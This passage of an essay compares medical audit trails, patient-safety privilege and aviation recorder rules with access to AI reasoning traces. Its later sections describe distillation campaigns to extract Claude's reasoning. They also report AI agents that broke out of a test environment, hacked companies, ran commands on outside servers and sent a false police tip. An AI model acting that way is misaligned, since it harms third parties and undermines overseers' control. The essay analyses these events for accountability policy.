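| AI scribe's audio and transcript | His remark about the allergy | Typically not | Probably, if they still exist |
| Safety analysis | Why nobody noticed the omission, and what to change | No | Very rarely |

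### The patient's copy

The main federal law on health information is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its access rule, 45 CFR 164.524, lets patients inspect and copy the information about them in a "designated record set", which includes medical and billing records and anything else the hospital uses to make decisions about patients. Patients don't need to sue or give a reason. The right lasts only as long as the hospital keeps the information, and HIPAA mostly leaves the required retention period to state law.

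The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2020) excludes two kinds of material from patients' right of access: psychotherapy notes, and material compiled for legal proceedings or in reasonable anticipation of them. The exclusion for psychotherapy notes is the closest HIPAA comes to protecting a private working note. A therapist's notes qualify if they document or analyse a counselling session and the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record, as Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* explains. Normally only the therapist who wrote them may use them for treatment, according to AAPC's *Psychotherapy Notes Require Extra Privacy Protection*.

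Such notes resemble a reasoning trace, because the therapist writes them for private use while working something out. But the exclusion is narrow and doesn't cover prescriptions, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, or any summary of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis or progress. A therapist can't keep these from the patient by filing them with the private notes. An AI provider has no such limit, and its reasoning summary can omit the deciding reason, as in the order for 390 boxes. Keeping the notes private also protects the patient, who may have told the therapist things that an insurer or relative shouldn't read, whereas an AI provider that withholds a trace is largely protecting its own technology.

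The exclusion for psychotherapy notes doesn't cover other doctors' working notes. In *Gomez v. Cabatic* (2018), a New York appeals court held that a patient's family can recover punitive damages from a medical professional who alters or destroys records to evade malpractice liability. New York Appellate Digest's *Punitive Damages Properly Sent to the Jury in This Medical Malpractice Action* reports that the doctor had destroyed handwritten notes from seeing a child who later died of undiagnosed diabetes. An AI agent that pays invoices is more like this doctor than like a therapist, so the psychotherapy exclusion is a weak argument for withholding the agent's trace.

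### What an audit trail reveals

HIPAA requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. It doesn't specify which events to log or how long to keep the logs, according to D3Rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*. A related rule requires hospitals to keep their security documentation for six years. It is debatable whether the logs count as documentation, but D3Rx calls six years "a defensible floor" for keeping them.

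A typical audit trail lists each person who opened the patient's record, when and where they opened it, and whether they viewed, wrote or edited something. It can identify a doctor who read the chart and wrote nothing. In *Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (Supreme Court, Monroe County, 2016), a hospital had sent a woman home with a diagnosis of constipation, and she died the next day of a twisted bowel. Her family wanted to know whether a senior emergency doctor had looked at her record. The printed chart didn't show this, so the judge ordered the hospital to produce the audit trail.

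JD Supra's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Production* describes a case in which the audit trail undermined a nurse's testimony. One twin had died in the womb about 30 minutes before delivery. The nurse said she had watched the fetal heart monitor vigilantly throughout her eight-hour shift, but the mother remembered seeing her only once or twice. The audit trail showed that the nurse had made most of her entries at the end of the shift. She said she had copied them from handwritten notes made at the time and then destroyed the notes.

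The trail recorded when the nurse typed each entry, not when she made the observation, so it didn't prove that she had neglected the mother. The handwritten notes might have settled the matter. The parents then obtained the trails of other patients she had been monitoring, with names removed, presumably to see whether she had been busy elsewhere.

The timestamps in a medical record can themselves be damning. *Time-stamped EMR entries turn cases from defensible to candidates for settlement* recounts a case in which a man became quadriplegic after a complication during surgery. The anaesthesiologist had recorded being present at the end of the operation, but had made the entry hours before it ended. This let the other side question everything else in the anaesthesiologist's notes.

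An audit trail can also clear a doctor. *Caution* describes a case in which a first printout of the record didn't mention that the patient had left against medical advice, but a later one did. It looked as if the doctor had added a defence after the fact, but the trail showed that the doctor had made the entry before the patient left. The patient's side still resisted, and the doctor's lawyers needed a representative of the software company to testify about how the system worked before the case was dismissed. A hospital may therefore need its vendor's help to explain a log that it can already read.

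### How claimants obtain the trail

LexBlog reports that audit trails began as a tool for catching privacy violations, and that defence lawyers still argue against their use in malpractice suits. Courts have increasingly rejected that argument, but practice varies by state. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2025) found no Oklahoma appellate ruling or statute on the question.

In *Burnette v. Nockels*, Marva Burnette alleged that surgeons had operated on the wrong part of her spine. Loyola University Medical Center gave her an audit trail covering about nine months. Her technical expert swore that the trail lacked standard fields, appeared to be filtered, and ended too early to show later changes to the record. Loyola denied filtering anything but offered no sworn statement from its own technical staff. On December 18, 2025, the Appellate Court of Illinois upheld an order letting the expert supervise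 Loyola's staff as they extracted the full trail, which he expected to take at most three hours.

The parties disputed whether HIPAA's access right covers audit trails. The court held that this didn't matter, because the ordinary discovery rules govern what a litigant gets. The ruling helped Burnette but left open whether a patient who hasn't sued can demand the audit trail.

In *Estate of Lasiw v. Pereira* (2023), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey set terms for such an inspection. The hospital had warned of cyberattacks and wanted the family's lawyer to carry at least $5 million in insurance against them. The court allowed four hours, during which hospital staff would control the mouse while the family's expert watched the screen and the family's lawyer asked for copies. The hospital's lawyers could object to particular items, for a judge to rule on later. The court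 also narrowed a demand for almost a year of logs from after the patient's discharge, because nothing in the existing trail suggested they would be useful.

A claimant can also demand a log that doesn't exist. In *Meherg v. Rush University Medical Center* (2025), which concerned a baby's brain damage, Rush's access logs showed who had opened the mother's record but not what they had changed. A second tool listed the changes but not their content. The mother wanted a log of every word added or deleted. The trial judge had seen such logs in other cases, decided that Rush was withholding one, and in 2022 entered judgment against it on liability.

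The state's supreme court made the trial judge withdraw that judgment. The appeals court then found no evidence that Rush's system could produce the log. Rush had already handed over every version of each edited entry, with its author and time, and the rules required no more. But the court also found that Rush had failed to disclose records from a separate computer system. The trial judge had rightly suspected that records were missing but had misidentified which ones. A judge who has seen one AI provider's records could easily make the same mistake about another provider's.

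Audit trails aren't always secure. Corboy & Demetrio (2014) cite a federal survey in which nearly half of hospitals reported that their systems let people inappropriately delete, disable or alter audit information. The evidence is old and systems may well have improved, but it is a reason to be cautious about lawyers' claims that nobody can escape the audit trail.

### Why safety analysis is privileged

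After a serious mistake, a hospital wants its staff to explain frankly what went wrong, but they may hold back if the patient's lawyer will read the answer. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 therefore created a voluntary system in which hospitals send reports to outside patient safety organisations. These combine reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and send back advice. According to the federal health department's *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality*, the aim is to let hospitals examine errors without fear of greater liability.

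The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes information that a hospital prepares for and reports to a patient safety organisation, as well as the organisation's own analysis. Courts generally can't order anyone to disclose it. One narrow exception applies in criminal cases, if a judge first reads the material in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

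The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *HHS Guidance Seeks to Clarify Scope of PSQIA* (2016) lists what it excludes: the medical record, billing and discharge information, anything that exists separately from the safety system, and records required by law. The man with the allergy could get his chart and use it in court, but not a memo on why the doctor overlooked the omission. By the same test, a reasoning trace would fall outside the privilege because it exists before any inquiry begins.

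The objection is that hospitals decide what goes into the protected system and can use it to hide facts. HHS warned in 2016 that some "may be attempting to misuse" the Act, HealthExec reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements*, some hospitals kept patient records only in the protected system and refused to disclose them. Others prepared a record that regulators required, destroyed the original and claimed the privilege for the remaining copy. HHS's guidance rejects both practices but doesn't establish how common they were. Patients can't easily find out, because the privilege prevents them from checking what a hospital has withheld under it.

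The line between the record and the review can blur in practice. Samuel Sweet died at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center in 2009, after staff had removed his breathing tube. His family alleged that someone made an entry in his chart three days later and then retracted it. Healthcare IT Today's *EMR Software and EHR Audit Trails* (2011) reports that the audit trail logged both steps. According to Health Care Renewal's *Sweet Death That Wasn't Very Sweet* (2011), the hospital's lawyer said the entry was part of a peer review, in which a colleague was working out how to create a warning about a difficult intubation. Both accounts fit the log, but the hospital had to explain the entry because it had been logged.

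State laws protect internal reviews too. In *De La Rosa v New York & Presbyt. Hosp* (2026), a case in New York County Supreme Court, a widow claimed that the hospital had known of her husband's suicidal history before he left and killed himself. The hospital's lawyers ended a doctor's deposition early, saying they were protecting confidential quality reviews. The judge ruled that the privilege doesn't cover what a witness personally knows about a patient's care, and ordered the deposition to resume under a referee who could rule on each objection immediately. She also ordered the hospital to produce audit trails for 37 days of hospital stays.

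### What hospitals keep from AI scribes

The transcript in the penicillin case may be the only evidence that the man mentioned his allergy. The Oman Observer article *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, while Microsoft keeps those from its scribe, Dragon Copilot, for up to 90 days. Only the draft note and the doctor's edits remain in the medical record. If the man asked questions after 45 days, the transcript would be gone at UCLA but might still exist at a hospital using Microsoft's tool.

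IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog's account of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US institutions delete the transcripts behind AI-written notes once the doctor has finalised the note. The main reason is fear of malpractice suits. Hospitals can also fairly say that recordings contain private remarks with no medical value. But the transcript is the best check on whether the AI wrote an accurate note. It could also help the doctor, for example by showing that the patient never mentioned an allergy.

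No federal rule specifically requires hospitals to keep AI scribe transcripts. Whether patients can see them depends partly on whether they belong to the designated record set, which includes records used to make decisions about patients. A patient could argue that a transcript qualifies because the doctor relied on a note drawn from it. The hospital could answer that the doctor relied only on the signed note. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* advises hospitals to settle this question in their policies.

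In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, the lawyer Alaap Shah recommends putting only clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, managing AI drafts under a retention policy, and storing system logs and confidence scores in technical files. Jim Flynn, also a lawyer, warns that keeping too much creates its own legal risk. Separating the records makes sense because the next doctor needs a short, accurate note, but it doesn't require a hospital to delete transcripts after two weeks.

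### Decision-support tools and device reports

Some hospital software recommends a diagnosis or warns of a dangerous prescription. Audit data can show which alerts appeared on a doctor's screen and which the doctor overrode, according to OTLA Trial Lawyer (2023), a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers. In the penicillin case, the system had no allergy on file, so the data would probably show that no alert appeared. Audit data wouldn't show why an AI model made a particular recommendation.

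Federal rules on access to an AI tool's reasoning apply mainly at the time of use. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device only if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, among other conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Starting in January 2025, a certification rule required makers of electronic record systems to let users see basic facts about predictive tools, such as the data used to train them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed dropping that requirement in December 2025. An on-screen explanation helps the doctor decide whether to follow the advice, but neither rule requires the hospital to save it for an investigator.

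If an AI tool counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, normally within 30 days. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers and hospitals must keep files on these events for at least two years, but the rules don't mention a model's reasoning. An AI scribe that only drafts notes probably isn't a device, so the man's reaction to penicillin might not lead to any report.

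The law requires hospitals' device reports, so the patient-safety privilege doesn't cover them. But a separate provision stops private litigants from using a report as evidence in a civil case, unless whoever made it knew it contained false information. An injured patient therefore has to prove the same facts from other records, even though the regulator can read the report and act on it.

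## How does aviation get recordings to investigators and limit other uses?

After an air crash, a government safety investigator takes the aircraft's recorders, reads them before anyone else and largely decides what the public learns from them. The investigator's job is to prevent another accident, while others decide who should pay or go to prison. Courts and prosecutors can sometimes get the recordings, but only if they meet extra conditions. In the US, investigators are never allowed to release cockpit audio to the public.

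An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, the pilots' conversation and background sounds, including engine noise and warnings. The flight data recorder resembles an AI agent's action log, while the voice recorder is closer to its reasoning trace because pilots often say aloud what they intend to do.

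### From the crash site to the laboratory

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the worldwide standards for accident investigation in Annex 13 to its founding treaty. The country where the aircraft crashed normally investigates. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, and it is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines.

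An airline's duty to preserve evidence begins with the accident, even if nobody has threatened a lawsuit. Under 49 CFR 830.10, reproduced in eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, the airline must preserve the wreckage and all records about the flight, the aircraft's maintenance and the crew, including the recordings, until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. It must also keep its own memos about the accident until the NTSB permits otherwise.

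The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) extends the duty to everyone involved, including the crew, maintenance companies, the manufacturer and air traffic controllers. They must take particular care that nobody erases recorded conversations after the flight.

Under the regulation, the lead safety investigator keeps the recorders even when prosecutors or a court are investigating the same crash. The judicial authority may send an official with the recorders to the laboratory. The investigator needs the judicial authority's agreement for any test that could damage the evidence, but can go ahead if the agreement doesn't come within two weeks. Where national law lets the judicial authority seize evidence, the investigator must still have immediate and unlimited access to it.

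Annex 13 calls for investigators to read the recorders without delay, according to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023). After a Learjet crashed in Florida on November 1, 2026, killing all nine people aboard, the NTSB recovered the voice recorder and sent it to its Washington laboratory, according to Aero Crew News' *NTSB Recovers Cockpit Voice Recorder from Fatal Florida Learjet Crash* (2026). Specialists there listen to cockpit recordings in soundproof rooms and prepare the transcript. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) warns employees that they face discipline if they release any of the contents early or without permission.

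Interested parties can take part in an investigation, within limits. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built may send representatives, who often bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. They get access to the evidence but can't reveal anything about the investigation's progress or findings without the investigating country's consent. In the EU, regulators' representatives may attend the flight data readout but not the playback of the cockpit recording.

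### Making the data readable

Even if a flight data recorder survives a crash undamaged, investigators may be unable to interpret its data, because it stores a stream of numbers without labels. The number 1,024 could mean an airspeed of 256 knots if its position in the stream is for airspeed in quarter-knots, or it could mean a flap angle on some other scale. The layout can differ even between aircraft of the same type.

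The recorded data stream, like an encrypted reasoning block, is useless on its own. US rules (14 CFR 121.344) therefore require airlines to keep enough documentation to convert the recorded numbers into units such as knots and degrees. European operating rules impose a similar duty and require airlines to keep the documentation up to date. Airlines must do this for every aircraft with a recorder, years before they know whether anyone will need the data.

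### Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

A duty to preserve a recording is of little use if nobody acts on it in time. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew returned safely, but the voice recorder, which held only the latest two hours of sound, kept running on the ground. Rogue Valley Times' *Alaska Airlines flight* reports that nobody pulled the recorder's circuit breaker, so new sound replaced the entire recording of the emergency.

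Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told the Associated Press (2024) that without the audio, investigators could not fully understand the challenges the crew had faced. They could still establish the mechanical cause from physical evidence, which showed that the plug had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held it. But Boeing had no record of the work on the plug, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage from the days when it was done.

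Such losses were common. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites an NTSB list of 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the recorder had overwritten the relevant sound, and at least 14 more by January 2024. In one of these events, in July 2017, an Air Canada jet at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. According to NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, it descended to about 100 feet above the taxiway, where four airliners were standing. Because the jet did not crash, its recorder kept power and continued recording, and it had overwritten the audio before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was.

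The remedy is a recorder that holds 25 hours. ICAO and the EU have required one on new large commercial aircraft since 2021. Congress required it in the US for airliners built after May 16, 2025, and the FAA's rule of February 2, 2026 extended it to other new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* gives the remaining deadlines. Heavier aircraft with fewer than 30 passenger seats must comply if built on or after February 2, 2027, and lighter ones if built on or after February 2, 2029. Existing airliners need new recorders by May 16, 2030. The statute sets that deadline itself, so it needs no further FAA rule.

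The FAA estimates that for a new aircraft, the longer recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Replacing recorders in existing aircraft is more expensive. The FAA put the equipment alone at $25,000 per aircraft, or about $582 million for 23,273 aircraft. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, which would cost about $338 million at the same price.

Even a 25-hour recording can be overwritten if nobody reports an incident and the aircraft keeps flying. The NTSB's final report on the Alaska accident, *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-25-04* (2025), therefore called for both longer recordings and effective airline procedures for saving the audio.

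### What the public and litigants can get

Two sections of Title 49 of the U.S. Code control access to cockpit recordings after an NTSB investigation. Section 1114 limits what the agency may publish, and section 1154 limits what parties to a lawsuit can obtain or use.

| Material | Can the public get it? | Can a party to a lawsuit get or use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit audio | Not from the NTSB | Only if the judge decides that the party can't have a fair trial without it |
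| Transcript, parts the NTSB considers relevant | Yes, at the public hearing or, if there is none, when most of the other factual reports come out | Yes |
| Transcript, remaining parts | No | Only if the audio is unavailable and the judge decides that a fair trial requires them |
| NTSB accident report | Yes | Not as evidence in a civil suit for damages |

Under section 1154 of the U.S. Code, the judge must review the recording in private before deciding whether to let a party have it. If the judge allows it, the judge must also issue a protective order that confines the recording to that case and to people who need it there. If the recording becomes evidence, the court must seal it. The NTSB's rules apply the ban on using its report only to the report with the Board's conclusions, not to the factual reports by its staff.

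The statute has no such ban for flight data, which can reach the public within days. On September 6, 2026, an Amazon Air cargo plane overran a runway in Miami, and five people died. *Investigators release information from flight data recorder in Miami plane crash* (Rose, 2026) reported that by September 9 the NTSB was releasing details from the data recorder that raised questions about the two pilots' actions. *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (ABC News, 2026) reported no indication that the speed brakes or thrust reversers had deployed, and said that information from the voice recorder would follow. The public can therefore learn early on roughly what a voice recorder captured, but can't hear the recording.

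In the EU, investigators who want to publish findings during an investigation must first send them to the victims and their relatives. They should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, they should publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The report may include protected material, such as part of a cockpit transcript, only if it is relevant to the analysis.

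### The Annex 13 test

Prosecutors who believe that a captain ignored a warning may want the cockpit recording for a manslaughter trial. Annex 13 prohibits its release unless an authority chosen by the investigating country decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) divides that decision into six steps.

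1. The authority identifies the public interest behind the request, here the administration of justice. Curiosity generally doesn't justify disclosure.
2. It checks whether Annex 13 protects the record. Cockpit recordings have protection whoever holds them, while witness statements and air traffic control recordings have it only in the investigators' hands.
3. It sends the prosecutors to the original source, if that source can supply the record. Investigators should keep only copies where possible, so that others can still get the originals elsewhere.
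4. It asks whether the trial involves an important disputed fact that the court can't determine without the recording.
5. If so, it weighs the competing interests.
6. It writes down its reasons, which later decisions can follow.

For the fifth step, Annex 13 lists nine factors, including the requester's purpose, the consent of the people recorded, any safeguards against wider release, an urgent danger to life, and signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. The prosecutors' request would be stronger if the captain had deliberately ignored the warning, but the pilots' refusal to consent would weaken it. ICAO offers no formula for weighing these factors, so two countries could reasonably decide the same request differently.

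A legislature can weigh the interests once for a whole class of records, as Congress did for cockpit audio, so that courts don't have to apply the test each time. Annex 13 separately requires countries to prevent the release of that audio to the public, though investigators may publish relevant parts of the transcript.

### Do people say less when they fear blame?

ICAO defends these limits with the same argument that supports the privilege for hospitals' safety analysis, that people hold back if others may use their words against them. This applies even to witnesses who are legally required to speak, because they still control how much they say. The manual supports the argument with a general principle from psychology, that people tend not to repeat behaviour that had unpleasant results, but it cites no measurement of how much information investigators have lost.

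Voluntary reporting programmes provide better evidence. In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for reporting hazards and mistakes, then concluded that its own power to punish people would deter them from reporting. Since 1976 NASA has received the reports instead and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

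Denmark went further in 2001 by requiring pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, while promising them confidentiality and freedom from punishment except in serious cases. Controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because reporting also became compulsory, the increase can't be attributed to the promise alone, but such a large increase is hard to explain if controllers still expected punishment.

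Many US airlines run two further programmes:

- In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report safety problems to a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. If the committee accepts a report, the employee may need more training but normally avoids punishment.
- In Flight Operational Quality Assurance, the airline routinely analyses data from ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as landings that are too fast. Typically only a designated gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can link the data to a crew. The FAA can't use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

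Other rules limit disclosure. The FAA can withhold information that people supply voluntarily under approved programmes. The NTSB must withhold voluntarily supplied safety information unrelated to an accident investigation if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing more. Older ICAO guidance recommends that each system for collecting safety data have a designated custodian, who releases information only with its originator's consent or under a defined exception.

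These protections don't always hold in court. After a Comair jet crash killed 49 people in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, lawyers for the victims' families asked for the airline's safety action reports. A federal judge refused to recognise a privilege for the reports.

The argument about candour applies less directly to recorders, which capture whatever pilots say unless switched off. Pilots might still talk less, which could be dangerous because crews rely on each other to speak up about problems. Several people who commented on the FAA's proposal for 25-hour recorders made this point, but they had no data showing that pilots do talk less. One anecdote suggests the opposite. Before a Delta flight crashed on takeoff in 1988, its crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits "so that we can get it on the recorder", according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings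 private* (2026).

Privacy is a stronger reason to protect the audio. Few other workers have to let a microphone record everything they say at work. Claims Journal (2024) quotes the Atlas Air pilots' union, which warned that longer recordings would "drastically increase the likelihood" of misuse or unauthorised release. A 25-hour recording may also include earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

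The FAA answered that it can't use these recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, and knew of no case in which it had misused one. But the FAA has no authority over what an airline does with a recording after getting the recorder back. The new rule therefore gave no protection to pilots who fear their employers more than the FAA.

### Objections to secrecy

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, thinks cockpit recordings should only ever be used for investigations. Families and prosecutors can object that this may deprive a court of the best evidence about a death. An injured person may have to give up evidence to protect future cooperation with investigators, even though they have no stake in it.

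In the British case *Rogers v Hoyle*, the family of a passenger who died in a biplane sued the pilot and wanted to use the official investigators' report as evidence. The pilot objected, but the High Court admitted the report in 2013, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2014. A family in the US could not have used the NTSB's conclusions as evidence.

On August 22, 2015, a vintage jet performing at the Shoreham air show in southern England crashed onto a busy road and killed 11 men. Police asked the High Court for cockpit film, statements the surviving pilot had made to safety investigators, and material from the investigators' tests. In 2016 the court let them have the film but refused the rest. It reasoned that disclosing the statements would deter people from speaking frankly to investigators in future. The film came from cameras that nobody had been legally required to install, and releasing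 it posed less of a threat to cooperation with investigators.

That division was sensible because the statements depended on the pilot's trust in the investigators, while the film would have shown the same events regardless. The jury saw the film and acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019. The local coroner later asked for protected material for the inquest into the deaths, and the High Court refused in 2022 because it found no credible evidence that the safety investigation had been incomplete or flawed.

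The press complains instead that the public has to rely on a transcript it can't check against the sound. In May 2026 people found a way around the US ban. The NTSB was investigating the crash of UPS Flight 2976, which had killed 15 people in Louisville, Kentucky, the year before. Its staff couldn't identify a high-pitched ringing in the cockpit recording, so they made spectrograms, which are images of the sound's frequencies, and the agency published them. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested online that someone could turn the images back into sound. John McElhone, who runs an electrical turbine company, did it in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He didn't post the result, but others posted theirs.

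The NTSB temporarily closed public access to its files on every investigation. Michigan Public reported on May 30 that most were available again, with 41 still under review. Homendy called posts with the reconstructed audio "disgusting" and "manipulated", and defended the ban as protecting privacy, investigations and bereaved families. Manley agreed that the agency should not have published the images, and regretted speculating about them in public. But he thought the pilots sounded calmer and more professional in the audio than they seemed in the transcript.

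## Who has a good claim to read the record, or to withhold it?

Providers have good reasons to withhold reasoning traces from their competitors and, mostly, from the public. Those reasons are much weaker when a customer who has suffered a loss asks to read one trace in confidence.

According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), OpenAI hid the trace of its first reasoning model in 2024 mainly for two reasons. It wanted to stop competitors from copying the model, and it feared that showing users the trace would create pressure to train the model to write only acceptable things there, which would make the trace useless for catching bad behaviour. Because OpenAI had not trained the model this way, the trace could contain unsafe text. A provider might also cite privacy, security and cost as reasons to withhold a trace.

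### Copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but competitors can use the same method to copy abilities they haven't developed. A trace is especially useful for this because it contains the working as well as the result.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning traces. Anthropic has an interest in these accusations, since it used the announcement to argue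 for export controls on AI chips, but other companies reported similar attempts. Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports.

The threat is real, but hiding the trace only partly protects against it. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges Anthropic counted. It was targeting programming and tool use, which a competitor can largely learn from visible answers and actions. DeepSeek got a substitute for the trace by asking for one.

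Distillation also needs many examples. Anthropic recognises an attack when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the two encrypted blocks from the furniture maker's fraudulent payment.

A provider could still object to a rule that let every customer have old traces decrypted on request. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If each account retrieved ten traces a year, the network would collect 200,000 traces, which is more text, and more useful text, than DeepSeek got from its whole campaign. The risk of copying therefore justifies keeping traces secret from competitors and asking customers to prove who they are and that they suffered a loss. It doesn't justify refusing a court or an investigator, because neither is building a model.

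Not all developers have thought secrecy necessary. In 2025, DeepSeek showed users the full trace of its R1 model, which proved very popular. Anthropic was still showing full traces that June, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

### Hazardous text

Korbak and colleagues point out that developers mostly don't supervise the trace, so it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent might work through some of the chemistry before it refuses. Anyone who published such traces in bulk would release the information the refusal was meant to withhold.

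Safety is a reason to withhold reasoning records on only a few subjects. A provider could run its existing filters for answers over an old record and withhold only the passages they flag. That would work badly after a cyberattack, when the filters might flag nearly everything, so someone trustworthy would have to read the unfiltered text.

A trace can also be hazardous because it reveals what an agent checks. A fraudster who learned that the furniture maker's agent compares only the order number and the amount could forge better invoices. This is a reason not to publish the trace, but also a reason to show it to the furniture maker, which has to repair the check.

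### Privacy

A trace often repeats personal data from the prompt, such as the clerk's name or a supplier's bank details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it only as long as they need it. A cautious lawyer might therefore conclude that it is safest not to store traces at all.

But the regulation also allows data to be kept as evidence. Article 17, the right to have data erased, doesn't apply to data that someone needs for a legal claim. Article 18 lets people insist that a company keep data about them that it no longer needs, if they need it for a legal claim of their own. They have to ask before the company deletes it, so the article would be little help to someone who learns of a loss after 45 days. On the whole, the regulation doesn't forbid companies to keep traces, but it is easier to reconcile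 with a fixed and justified retention period than with keeping them forever.

Privacy is rarely a good reason to withhold a trace from the deployer, which usually supplied the personal data itself. The exception is personal information that the model infers. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to bring some payments forward because he has hospital appointments, and the trace includes speculation that he is seriously ill and may resign. His employer never had that guess and shouldn't get it by asking about an invoice, so someone would have to remove the passage before releasing the trace.

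Privacy is a strong reason against publication. The people whose details appear in a trace usually don't know it exists, so they can't object.

### Security and cost

METR, whose evaluators read hidden traces, treats them as sensitive, but not as the most sensitive information a provider has. It sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity and puts output that includes hidden traces at the second-highest (METR, 2026). That level is above unpublished results of tests on public models and below information about a model's architecture, its training or a company's internal incidents.

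Even a careful holder like METR can expose data by accident. In May 2026, a flaw in its public transcript viewer exposed a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly included some third-level data. An outside researcher reported the problem. Attackers were probing METR's systems in the same period, but METR believes they didn't find the flaw.

Each additional holder of a record gives thieves another target. This is a reason to keep few copies and, when possible, to have readers inspect the record where it is stored. It isn't a reason to make the provider the only reader, since thieves also attack companies that run models.

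Cost is the weakest reason for withholding a record. A trace of 40,000 tokens takes up about 160 kilobytes as plain text. Storing a billion of them, or 160 terabytes, costs roughly $4,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices, which a company with that many traces can afford. Finding, redacting and interpreting the right trace costs far more because it takes people's time. A provider might reasonably charge for retrieval or turn down a request when only a trivial sum is at stake.

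### The argument from accountability

If only the provider reads the traces, it decides what everyone else learns about its model's conduct. In a November 2026 article, O'Keefe and Winter insist that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They describe that year's incidents in the language of criminal law, writing that AI "turned guilty" and calling the attack on Hugging Face a "conspiracy". They also list an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems, a Google model that broke out of another organisation's test environment and hacked several companies, and Anthropic agents that ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

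The false tip illustrates why accountability might depend on readable reasoning. If a person had sent it, the police would want to know whether the sender believed it. An agent might have misread some evidence, thought the police department was part of a simulation, or made up the report to finish a task, and the message would look the same in each case. But each cause would need a different remedy, and most people would blame the developer more for an agent that invents crimes than for one that misreads a file. If nobody can read the reasoning, the developer can call every such case an honest mistake.

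One could answer that the law often holds companies responsible regardless of anyone's state of mind. The maker of a kettle that explodes has to pay for the damage even if nobody learns why it exploded. If developers had to pay for the damage their agents caused, victims wouldn't need the trace, and the rule would work just as well for a model that didn't write one.

That is a good answer where one company clearly caused the harm and the victim only wants money. It doesn't help much with the forged invoice, because the fraudster, the provider and the furniture maker all contributed to the payment, and how they should share the loss depends on why the agent paid. Nor does anyone learn from compensation alone how to prevent the next such payment.

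O'Keefe and Winter are concerned with AI that can't be monitored at all, and an AI whose trace the provider can read isn't in that category. But the difference matters less for accountability than it seems, because the only possible reader is a company that may have to answer for the loss.

### The deployer and its employees

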